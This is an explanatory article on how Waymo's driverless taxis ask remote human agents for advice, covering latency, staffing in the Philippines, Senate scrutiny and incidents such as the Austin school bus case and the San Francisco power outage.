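# Waymo's remote assistance: the people who advise its driverless taxis

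## How a Waymo car asks a person for help

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs a driverless taxi service. A passenger orders a car by phone, the car arrives empty, and its own software drives the whole trip. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports a recall of the entire fleet, which numbered 4,488 cars at the end of November 2026. The cars operate in 15 US cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo puts the number of its operating areas at 13, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

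In February 2026, Waymo had 3,000 cars and gave over 400,000 rides a week, according to its own *Advice, not control* (2026). By October, the service had grown to more than half a million paid rides a week, and the company reportedly planned to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026). Most of these trips are probably in California, which had 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to state data cited in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

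When a Waymo car's software can't clearly interpret a scene, the car can send a question to a human agent in an operations centre, who looks through the car's cameras and sends back an answer. Waymo described this service in a May 2024 blog post, *Fleet response*, and compared it to phoning a friend. The company called the service "fleet response" then, but now mostly calls it "remote assistance". Nearly all the public information about how it works comes from Waymo, so what follows is largely the company's own description.

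### Level 4, remote assistance and remote driving

The terms here come from J3016, a document from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. The hardware and software that drive a car make up its automated driving system, or ADS; Waymo calls its own the "Waymo Driver". The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating, and watching and responding to the road. At Level 4, the second-highest of SAE's levels, the ADS does all of that work, but only in certain areas or conditions, and no human has to stand ready to take over. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, adds in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) that a Level 4 system should manage its own failures and come to a safe stop unaided. Waymo classes its own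 system as Level 4.

A Level 4 car should never need a person to stay safe, but it may well need one to continue its trip. J3016 distinguishes two kinds of remote help. In remote assistance, a person gives information or advice to a driverless car while the car's own system continues to drive. In remote driving, often called teleoperation, the person performs some or all of the dynamic driving task in real time.

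The industry has since distinguished remote assistance from driving more sharply. In 2023, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an SAE-affiliated group, announced a best-practice document on remote assistance that Aurora, a driverless trucking company, helped write. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) explains that, under this document, a remote assistant cannot perform the dynamic driving task, and the ADS alone determines how to carry out a suggestion safely. An agent can therefore have a lot of influence over where a car goes and still count as an assistant, as long as the car's system plans and performs the movement and can decline it.

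Tesla lets remote operators take direct control of its robotaxis in Austin as a last resort, according to its reply to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts, who wrote to several companies in February 2026 to ask about their remote staff. The operators can take over only once the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the system limits them to 10 mph. Waymo told Markey that it has never used remote driving and that nobody can start driving one of its cars remotely. Press reports sometimes blur the distinction between advising a car and driving it. Stumpf, for example, writes that Waymo needs "teleoperators" to steer cars out of traffic jams, which contradicts the company's account.

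### From question to answer

The car itself starts a request for help. In Waymo's letter to Markey of 17 February 2026, Ryan McNamara, the company's head of operations and a former naval aviator, rejected Markey's comparison of the agents to aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from beginning to end. Waymo's agents do not follow any particular car or group of cars, and they are not expected to notice when a car is in difficulty. Zoox, another robotaxi operator, says its remote staff do monitor the fleet but give guidance only when a car requests it.

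The ADS sends a question when more context might help with an ambiguous situation. Waymo says this includes situations in which the ADS could confidently proceed. Waymo has not published the exact threshold for asking. A limit of this arrangement is that the ADS sends no question when it misclassifies a scene with high confidence.

The request then goes to a pool of on-duty agents, and Waymo's software passes it only to an available agent who is trained and certified for that type of question. Each agent's account opens only the tools that agent is qualified to use, and agents cannot access the system that enforces these limits.

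Meanwhile, the car may keep driving or wait, depending on the scene. Either way, the ADS keeps performing the dynamic driving task and revising its plan as the surroundings change. Other companies' cars seem to wait more routinely. Motional, a robotaxi developer with a remote centre in Las Vegas, told Markey that its cars typically ask for help when they are stationary or moving very slowly. Waymo has not said how often its cars are stationary or moving slowly when they ask.

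Waymo said both in 2024 and in its letter to Markey that when its cars ask for help, they resolve the "vast majority" of situations by themselves. The letter specifies that they do so before an agent answers. This is plausible, since a delivery van blocking a lane may pull away within seconds. But outsiders cannot check the claim, because Waymo keeps confidential both the number of requests and the share that change a car's plan. It says only that requests per mile have fallen materially over time.

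The share of requests that lapse before a person answers is hard to interpret without knowing how often the cars ask for help. If, hypothetically, cars asked once every 100 miles and nine in ten requests lapsed, the four million miles that the fleet drove each week in February would still have produced 4,000 human answers a week. The requests that people answer are presumably also the harder ones, since the easy ones have had time to resolve themselves.

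According to Waymo, an agent who takes up a live request sees real-time video from the car's exterior cameras alongside a three-dimensional picture of what the car perceives around it. The 3D picture comes from the car's own perception, so any mistake in that perception will show up there too, whereas the video lets the agent judge the street directly. The agent can also rewind the feeds, which helps when something important has already happened or is now hidden behind another vehicle.

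The agent then replies, and the ADS uses the reply, rejects it or delays acting on it. In a demonstration video that Waymo describes in its letter, an agent suggests a route while a cyclist is about to enter the proposed path. The car waits until the road clears, then backs up to make space. The agent proposes that it rejoin the road, and it does so. Waymo says that it designed the ADS to reject unsafe path suggestions and that it tests this behaviour in every software release.

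If the car proceeds, the agent returns to the pool, and the next request may come from a different car. Waymo says an interaction typically lasts only seconds. An agent therefore handles a single question from a trip, with whatever context the rewound video provides.

### What an agent can tell the car

The tasks differ a good deal in how far they shape the car's path. Some do not touch it. An agent may check whether anyone is still in the car, or whether the last passenger left it dirty. Such checks imply some view of the interior, although Waymo's 2024 description of the tools mentions only exterior cameras. (Motional says that its own agents have no access to interior cameras or sound.)

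Other requests are questions of fact, and some need only a yes or no. In January 2026, a Waymo that had stopped in Austin asked, "is this a school bus with active signals?", according to the record of an NTSB investigation. The agent gave the wrong answer. Such an answer proposes no route, but it can determine whether a stopped car starts moving, so the amount of steering in a piece of advice is a poor guide to its importance.

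Advice about lanes affects the car's path more directly. Waymo's example from 2024 is a construction site where an unusual pattern of cones could mean that a lane shifts or that it closes. The car may ask an agent to confirm which lane the cones are meant to close. The agent's answer removes one option from the car's plan, and the ADS does the rest of the planning. Waymo calls this an indirect influence on the path. The agent can also go further and explicitly request that the car use a particular lane.

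In the most complex cases, the agent proposes a path for the car to evaluate. Waymo gives the example of a truck that cannot get past on a narrow street. Waymo's cars do not ordinarily drive across private driveways, but the agent can see that using one would make room for the truck, and guides the car to clear the street. Part of the agent's role is to judge that using a driveway is socially acceptable in this situation. May Mobility, a driverless vehicle operator based in Michigan, describes the function in similar terms. Its agents can approve choices that take a vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior", but the vehicle's system must still validate them.

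The mix of questions can change as the software improves. Motional reports that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual static obstacles, and that the share has since dropped to about 6% as its cars got better at changing lanes and steering around things. Waymo has published no comparable figures, though it too says its cars need less help than they used to.

### The delay between car and agent

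Latency is the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the agent. It excludes the time the agent spends looking at the scene and entering a reply. Waymo gives a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for its overseas centres, which are in the Philippines. The full exchange, from the car's request to the arrival of advice, takes "a matter of seconds" on average, according to the letter to Markey.

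These latencies look ordinary for the industry. May Mobility reports 100 to 140 milliseconds to its single centre, and Nuro, another developer of self-driving systems, reports a total delay of a few hundred milliseconds. Waymo adds that physical distance matters much less than the route a signal takes through the network, noting that its two US sites have the same latency although they are more than 1,000 miles apart. Waymo's figures are medians, so half of its transmissions take longer. Markey had also asked for the worst-case latency, which Waymo did not supply.

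A car travelling at 35 mph covers 51.3 feet per second. It moves about 7.7 feet in 150 milliseconds and about 12.8 feet, a little less than its own length, in 250 milliseconds.

These distances would matter greatly to a remote driver, who would see the road as it was 7.7 or 12.8 feet earlier. A command to brake would then have to travel back to the car. If that takes equally long, the car travels 15.4 feet (US) or 25.7 feet (abroad) during the link's delays. If the driver also needs one second to react, the car covers about 67 or 77 feet before the brakes respond, compared with 51 feet for a driver in the seat with the same reaction time. The link can also slow down without warning, so a remote driver could not learn to compensate for a fixed delay. Waymo says it has never adopted remote driving because of this sensitivity to latency. This also makes sense of Tesla's 10 mph limit, since a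 car at that speed moves only 3.7 feet in 250 milliseconds.

If a reply takes five seconds, a car holding a speed of 35 mph would travel about 257 feet before receiving it. The longer round trip to an agent overseas would add 0.2 seconds, or 4%, to that delay. With a delay that long, no agent could prevent a collision, whether in Arizona or the Philippines, and Waymo says it did not design the requests for that purpose. The ADS handles braking and evasive steering without needing to consult anyone.

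Delay can make advice out of date. The agent answers a question about the scene as it was when the video left the car, and a pedestrian may have stepped out by the time the answer arrives. As a safeguard, Waymo's ADS keeps checking a suggestion against current conditions while carrying it out. Zoox makes the same argument for its own cars, saying they would not act on guidance that conflicts with what is actually there. The argument is strong for a proposed path, since the car can compare the path with what its sensors detect at that moment. It is weaker for a question of fact, because the car sent the question when its software could not answer it confidently, and so it has less to check the reply against.

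### When the connection fails

Waymo's agents have instructions to escalate the problem if latency becomes significant. If the car cannot hold a stable connection, the ADS should find a safe place and pull over, and Waymo says its cars can keep driving safely while they look for one. SAE calls a stable stopped state like this a "minimal risk condition". If an entire operations centre goes down, the system automatically reassigns that centre's work to another centre.

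The same principle applies to collisions. A car that detects one should pull over whether or not an agent confirms it. Waymo designed its alerts to reach an agent in about 100 milliseconds, and the agent then confirms that a collision has occurred.

Waymo's wording suggests that a car that loses its link does not simply finish its trip. If so, the car can drive from moment to moment without the link but needs it to stay in service. Motional says more explicitly that it brings a disconnected car to a safe state "out of an abundance of caution". All of these statements describe how the cars are designed to behave. Markey also asked for the internal policies for failed or degraded connections, but Waymo withheld them as confidential, so there is no public measure of how often its cars lose contact or where they end up when they do.

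The ADS may keep the car stopped even after an agent has replied, if it determines that this is the safest course. Sometimes the car later resumes by itself, and sometimes Waymo's roadside crew has to come and drive it away manually. The wait is mostly a nuisance to other people on a quiet street, but a car stopped in a travel lane on a fast road is a hazard until the crew arrives.

For that case Waymo has built a tool that goes further than advice about lanes or paths. Waymo told Markey that the tool is for moving a stopped car fully onto the shoulder of a high-speed road from the lane beside it. A specially trained agent in the United States, who belongs to a senior group called the Event Response Team, can prompt the car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph and at fixed steering angles. Latency is hardly an obstacle at that speed, since the car travels only about five inches in 150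 milliseconds. There is dispute over whether the agent is then driving the car.

Waymo said that as of 17 February 2026 no one had used the tool outside training. It is unclear whether anyone has used it since. Occasions to use it have become rarer. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November 2026, after its cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and that within days the company had taken its cars off freeways in every other market. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* says this left the fleet mainly on local roads and minor state highways.

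## What happens when help is wrong, late or never requested

For remote assistance to work, the car has to detect that it needs help, an agent has to answer correctly and in time, and the car has to be able to act on the advice. Since late 2025, Waymo's cars have had problems at each of these steps.

### A wrong answer: the Austin school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo was driving east on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, an undivided road with two through lanes each way. A westbound school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The NTSB has published a preliminary account of what happened next, based on video.

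The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth car went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo and the car behind it then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, without a crash.

The Waymo complied with the law until the agent replied, although four human drivers had just broken it. The NTSB has not explained the agent's mistake, and it has not published what the agent could see or how long the reply took. According to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), the passing traffic prompted the Waymo's request for help, but the NTSB's account gives only the order of events. If The Star is right, the other drivers' lawbreaking lowered the software's confidence in a correct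 interpretation of the scene.

Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 for passing school buses, but for a different fault. It reported that fault to the federal vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's cars have features that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the ADS predicts what other road users will do. After that, the ADS classified some cars that were stopping for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on. Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

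That explanation does not involve agents. The fix stops the ADS from prioritizing traffic flow over staying stopped for a bus with active signals. In January, the car was uncertain whether the signals were active, and the agent's answer removed its reason to wait. A better rule for school buses would not help when the car is relying on an agent's answer that there is no school bus with active signals ahead.

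The NTSB is also investigating a later incident, on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route, and it has since added another from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). The Austin school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during pickup and drop-off hours, but Waymo refused.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the December recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Opening an inquiry does not establish that the fix failed, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software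 Fix* (2026).

The public doesn't know how many of the later incidents involved an agent's answer. If many did, Waymo would have to fix the agents' training and tools as well as the driving software. The NTSB has yet to determine a probable cause. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in the safety of self-driving vehicles, wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the agency's final report would likely take 12 to 24 months.

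### What the car can check in an answer

Waymo's assurance that its cars reject unsafe suggestions concerns paths, where an agent's mistake conflicts with what the sensors detect. The "No" in Austin probably didn't conflict with the sensor data, since the car could pass the bus without hitting anything. In its recall filing, Waymo points out that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people still worked fully while its cars were passing school buses. That protects a child whom the sensors can detect in time, but drivers have to stay stopped for a school bus partly because a child may run out from out of sight.

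Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told senators in February 2026 that Waymo "is always in charge of the dynamic driving task", as SFist (2026) reported. Nothing in the NTSB's account contradicts this. The ADS did the driving in Austin, but it acted on false information from a person.

A simple calculation shows why a false fact is hard for the car to catch. Suppose that the car puts the chance of active signals at 60%, and that agents answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time, whichever answer is correct. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active after all is

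(0.60 × 0.02) ÷ (0.60 × 0.02 + 0.40 × 0.98) ≈ 3%.

A car that relies on its agents' answers would therefore go. If it had initially estimated a 95% chance that the signals were active, the same "No" would lower that to about 28%, which is still high enough to justify staying put or asking again. These numbers are invented, and Waymo has not published how its cars weigh an agent's answer against their own perception. Since the car asks mostly when it is unsure, the 60% case is probably more typical.

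A second opinion would help because two independent wrong answers are far less likely than one. In the 60% example, a second "No" would cut the remaining chance to less than 0.1%. The real gain would be smaller, however, because two agents who look at the same unclear video may well make the same mistake. The car could also keep checking the lights and stop arms after the reply and stop again if they appeared active. In Austin, the car went past even though the arms stayed out the whole time.

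### A late answer: the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm before they proceed. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo's own account, reports that the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests. The resulting backlog delayed replies and, in some cases, added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment, when its fleet was smaller.

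City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang (2026), *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of a city hearing on 2 March instead describes more than 1,500 stalled cars (SFCTA (2026)). One car can stop several times, so the two figures do not measure the same thing. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car by hand.

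At least three Waymos got in the way of emergency crews. One delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire. In January, Waymo told the state's utilities commission that its stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

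Waymo says its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. If every crossing had prompted a question that took an agent 20 seconds to answer, the total would have been about 39 hours of work. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (early 2026). They could have finished that work in a little over half an hour, so the backlog needs further explanation. The requests may have bunched tightly, taken much longer than usual or come repeatedly from the same cars. Fewer agents may also have been on duty in December, or fewer may have been qualified to answer this type of question.

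Stalled cars may create more work. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points to images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require someone to move the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case. Waymo's practice of giving agents one question at a time seems poorly suited to clearing a jam this way.

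Koopman saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and called the episode an "operational management failure", according to Fortune (2025). The software waited for confirmation, as its designers intended. But having enough agents for ordinary days works only if cars run into trouble more or less independently of one another, and a power cut causes trouble for hundreds of them at once.

The surge also made Waymo slower to answer its hotline for emergency services. City officials complained that one response took almost an hour. Waymo eventually suspended the service and told its cars to pull over. Mayor Daniel Lurie says this followed a call to the company's chief executive, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). At the March hearing, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of agents to cars or say when it would have more capacity to respond.

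Waymo's main remedy is to have its cars request help less often. It can now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars at dark lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told the hearing. This should prevent the same queue from forming again, but it leaves the software to handle more situations without the human check that Waymo once thought worthwhile. Police often direct traffic by hand when the lights are out. Rivers reports that Waymo recalled its fleet in November 2026 partly because cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, though no public evidence links that fault to the change in how cars handle outages.

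### When the car needs someone on the spot

Early one Sunday in March 2026, a Waymo was picking up a passenger near the scene of a mass shooting in Austin. It tried to make a U-turn and stopped sideways across the road, with an ambulance behind it. In a bystander's video, a police officer arrives after about 30 seconds and scans a code on the side of the car to reach Waymo's staff. The officer took another 30 seconds to get in, and nearly a minute more to switch off the automated driving and move the car to a parking garage. Waymo says the episode lasted less than three minutes. The ambulance found another route, and police say there were no serious consequences.

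It is unclear whether the car had asked an agent for help before the officer arrived. Even a prompt and correct answer might not have been enough, since the ADS could have rejected it. According to Axios, the car was trying to do two things at once and could not choose between them. Waymo has ruled out remote driving, so when advice fails, someone has to get into the driver's seat. An officer is likely to be nearby at a shooting, but not at most places where a car might get stuck. Moving the car also took the officer away from an emergency. Waymo and San Francisco officials agreed at the March hearing that companies rely too much on emergency crews to move disabled cars.

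Remote staff can be more useful once a car has stopped and the immediate danger has passed. On 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl ran into the road between two queued cars near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. A Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, then stopped in its lane. An agent in Novi called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, where it waited for the police, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The girl reported minor injuries.

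No agent could have answered in time to prevent the impact. Afterwards the agent could do things that the ADS could not, such as speak to an emergency dispatcher. Waymo says a car that detects a collision should pull over without waiting for an agent, but this one stopped in its lane and moved to the kerb only later. The NTSB has not explained the delay, though staying still just after hitting a child may have been safer.

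### No request: the freeway construction zones

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six of its trips in Phoenix went past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Elliot Slade, a passenger on Highway 101 that month, said the car first tried to merge into other lanes, then "went through the cones and then sped up straight away". A highway patrol car chased the Waymo while someone shouted at it to stop, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026).

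Waymo restricted freeway driving and decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company attributes the fault to cars "failing to recognize the construction zone", giving too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, after it started installing new software. Passenger rides resumed in late July, according to press reports.

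The problem returned in the autumn. The November recall notice lists at least eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Three cars entered a coned-off closure on US 101 near Burlingame. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, dates this to 5 November, whereas Wilkins places it a few days after a software update on 6 November. The update failed to prevent the incident only if the later date is correct.

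In another incident, which Popa dates to 6 November, a Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break on Interstate 280, weaving slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. The two November incidents led to the freeway ban, which California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) justified by calling Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". To get the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

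During the nationwide pause that followed, Waymo kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where people direct traffic by hand.

It is unknown whether any of these cars consulted an agent. Waymo does not say in its filing on the spring incidents, and the DMV does not say in its published statements on the November ones. The causes Waymo gives suggest that at least some cars did not request help, since nothing would prompt a car to request help with a construction zone it had not recognised. A car that detected the cones but prioritised another hazard might have requested help, but at 65 mph it would have travelled about 477 feet during a five-second exchange.

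Agents do not watch the cars, which limits the mistakes they can correct. Suppose that, without help, the cars would misjudge 100 scenes, and that they request help with 90 of them. Perfect agents could correct those 90, but the cars would still misjudge the other 10. Reducing that number would require better driving software, more frequent requests for help or warnings from an outside source, since better training for agents and faster connections would not affect it.

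When cars ask for help more often, they add to the workload of the same pool of agents who fell behind in San Francisco. After the power cut, Waymo reduced the need for cars to ask about dark signals, but its remedy for the spring freeway incidents included changes to "enable more Remote Assistance capability" once a car has entered a construction zone. Help at that stage could shorten the car's time in the zone but not prevent it from entering. The filing does not specify whether the car must still request that help.

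Having people watch the cars continuously would take far more staff. With about 70 agents on duty for more than 3,000 cars, each agent would have had to follow roughly 43 at a time. Waymo reviews incidents afterwards. Its safety committee met on 20 April to discuss the Phoenix incidents, nine days after the first and one day after the other five. It also met the day after the seven Bay Area incursions in May. Such reviews can keep the rest of the fleet from repeating a mistake, but they happen too late to protect the people who were working in the closed lanes at the time.

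## Who the agents are, and the Senate testimony about the Philippines

Waymo had described its remote assistance publicly since 2024, but the agents who provide it attracted little notice until 4 February 2026, when the Senate Commerce Committee questioned Mauricio Peña, the company's chief safety officer. On 17 February, Waymo disclosed that about half of the agents work in the Philippines.

### The hearing

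On 3 February 2026, the day before the hearing, Markey wrote to Waymo and six other companies with 14 questions about their remote staff. In the letter to Waymo, he complained that the company had said little about these people, including whether they worked in the United States, and argued that all of them should be based there.

*Written Testimony* (Peña, 2026), a prepared statement, covers Waymo's crash record, its internal safety reviews, competition from Chinese companies and the case for a national law on self-driving vehicles. It discusses the mechanics, technicians and dispatchers who support the fleet, but mentions neither remote assistance nor the Philippines.

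Senator Markey asked whether a human helps the car through difficult driving scenarios, and Peña said yes, according to The Blaze. Peña also said that the agents give guidance and do not drive. When Markey asked where they work, Peña said that some are abroad and, after a further question, named the Philippines, the Daily Caller News Foundation reports. Markey then asked what share of them work overseas, and Peña replied, "I just don't have that number."

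Markey called the arrangement "completely unacceptable". He objected that the agents might act on outdated information, that hackers might exploit the overseas operation and that nobody knew whether the agents held US driving licences. Peña answered the security concern only in general terms, saying that Waymo looks for vulnerabilities and assesses risks, according to SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns*. He could not say what share of the agents worked abroad. This was probably the most important gap, since a few night-shift staff would be a very different matter from half the workforce.

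### How many agents there are, and where

Waymo said in its letter of 17 February that it has about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, in four centres: one in Arizona, one in Michigan and two in Philippine cities that it did not name. About half of the agents are in the United States, but Waymo did not say whether that split holds at every hour of the day.

Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or 294 people working 40 hours each, not counting time for leave, breaks or retraining. If half of them are in the Philippines, Waymo relies on roughly 150 people there.

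Waymo does not appear to have published a newer count. Its service grew from six metropolitan areas in February to 15 cities by August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Its fleet has grown by about half since the letter. The figure of 70 may therefore be out of date, although Waymo expects its cars to need less help per mile and says it will adjust staffing accordingly.

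Waymo oversees its Philippine agents through outside vendors. Supervisors help the agents in real time and check the quality of their work together with Waymo's own managers. Waymo did not name the vendors or say whether it employs its US agents directly. Tesla and Aurora told Markey that their remote staff are their own employees.

The senior, US-based Event Response Team handles emergencies. Its members respond to collisions, talk to police and passengers, collect data for regulators and arrange towing. The Philippine agents get the less complex requests, but even a simple question can have serious consequences, as happened with the Austin school bus. Waymo has not said which types of questions its overseas agents answer.

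### Qualifications and oversight

An agent in the Philippines must hold a driving licence that the country's Land Transportation Office recognises and speak English to at least level B2 (upper intermediate) on the Common European Framework. Waymo also requires applicants to have five years of clean driving and to pass a criminal background check, a drug test, and assessments of colour vision and spatial recognition.

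Waymo randomly tests 45% of the agents for drugs and alcohol every three months. If it draws each sample independently, about 9% of agents would go a year without a random test. It also tests agents it has reason to suspect. Markey had pointed out that no federal or state law explicitly requires remote staff to be sober on duty, so these tests are largely Waymo's own policy.

New agents attend lectures on how the ADS works, watch experienced colleagues, practise on recordings of real events and then use the live tools under supervision. They must pass a certification test for each type of request before they answer it on their own, and all agents recertify every six months. Waymo scores them on correctness and handling time. Team leads hold monthly coaching sessions and use a sample of cases to find gaps in agents' knowledge. An agent who makes a mistake loses certification immediately and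 must complete remedial training before returning.

This scheme is fairly demanding on paper, but no results from it are public, such as a pass rate or an error rate. Without those, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether agents in Michigan answer more accurately than agents in the Philippines.

For security, agents use company devices and sign in with a hardware-based proof of identity as well as their ordinary credentials. They may not bring personal electronics onto the operations floor. Waymo encrypts the data sent between cars and centres, logs every interaction and audits the logs regularly.

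TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, audited the remote assistance programme in 2025 and spent several days at one of the centres, which Waymo did not name. Waymo reports that the auditors found its practices in line with the industry's best-practice document on remote assistance. Markey had already criticised that document for failing to identify the safety risks that remote assistance could introduce, so the audit is unlikely to have settled his doubts.

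### The case against agents abroad, and Waymo's replies

Markey argues that a foreign licence is no substitute for passing a US driving test, because the rules of the road differ. Waymo replies that its overseas agents never drive the cars and that it trains them on local road rules. Training on the rules seems more useful for this job than a licence, since driving tests also cover skills that agents never need, such as parking. Rules also differ between states, and an agent in Arizona who advises a car in Atlanta has not necessarily passed a Georgia test. Still, a US licence would give some outside assurance of basic knowledge, whereas Waymo decides what its own training covers and who passes.

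The agent who gave the wrong answer in the Austin school bus case was in Michigan, so the case is not evidence against overseas staffing. Knowing whether agents in the Philippines would do as well on average as those in the United States would require error rates from both countries.

Markey is also concerned about how far away the agents are. At the hearing, he said Waymo has "critical safety employees who may need to intervene in a split second" outside the country, according to SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars*. Waymo replies that its cars handle emergencies without them. Moving the agents to Arizona would not meet Markey's objection, because they take seconds to answer wherever they are.

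In his February letter, Markey also warned that hostile actors could seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". Going by Waymo's description of its system, this is unlikely. Its agents have no remote steering wheel or pedals, its cars can reject unsafe paths, and only specially trained US staff are allowed to use the tool for moving a stopped car. An intruder would also have to wait for a car to send a request.

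A more realistic danger is that an intruder or a bribed agent would give false answers. The car in Austin acted on a false answer, presumably an honest mistake, and it might well have acted on a deliberate one. An intruder could also leave requests unanswered and strand cars in traffic, though Waymo says it can reassign a centre's work to the others. Any of this could also happen in Michigan, but US police and courts would find it harder to reach culprits in the Philippines. Waymo does not address that difference in its letter, and instead cites its support for a Commerce Department rule on foreign technology in connected vehicles, which it describes as covering software and hardware.

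Waymo's reply gives the least detail on privacy. Markey asked about the company's policies on keeping and accessing data, and Carter (2026), a Republican congressman from Georgia, asked whether foreign staff can access recordings of conversations inside the cars. Encryption and the ban on personal devices make leaks less likely, but Waymo did not say how long it keeps the video that agents see, or whether agents abroad can see or hear passengers.

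Waymo says it wants a mix of local and international agents so that it can offer round-the-clock service as it expands around the world. It also says the number of agents "pales in comparison" with the local jobs it creates, which it puts at hundreds in the cities it serves. In the written testimony, Peña cited an estimate of 190 jobs for every 1,000 vehicles, from manufacture to repair, which would mean 570 jobs for the 3,000 cars Waymo had in February. The 150 or so agents in the Philippines are not negligible next to that number, although the estimate is not a count of Waymo's own workforce. The company has not explained why it chose the Philippines or what it pays there. Lower wages are an obvious possible reason, and Carter alludes to "cost-cutting" in his letter.

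### Markey's report on seven companies

On 31 March, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), based on the seven companies' replies and further correspondence with some of them. Waymo was the only company with agents abroad and the only one where a substantial share of agents had no US driving licence. Motional has a few who cannot get one because of a physical disability. These findings are reliable because they rest on what the companies said about themselves. All seven declined to say how often their staff step in.

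The report is weaker on latency. Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. They acknowledge that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. But they also suggest that May Mobility's worst case of 500 milliseconds and Zoox's 333 milliseconds may both be too slow for useful guidance in a dangerous situation. Since the car keeps driving itself while an agent answers, there is little reason to expect a threshold for remote driving to apply to advice.

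The report also treats Waymo's slower overseas link as evidence against the company's claim that the network route matters more than physical distance. But the report's figures for Motional weaken that argument. Motional's agents are all in the United States, yet signals from its cars take 300 milliseconds to reach them, longer than Waymo's median of 250 milliseconds to the Philippines. Signals from Motional's agents to its cars take only 80 milliseconds. The two companies may measure latency differently, but distance clearly doesn't explain all of the variation.

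Markey's staff ask whether the agent in the Austin school bus incident had a US licence and whether a slow connection had supplied outdated information. They do not mention that the agent was in Michigan. Their better point is that the car followed bad advice, which is a problem wherever the agent works.

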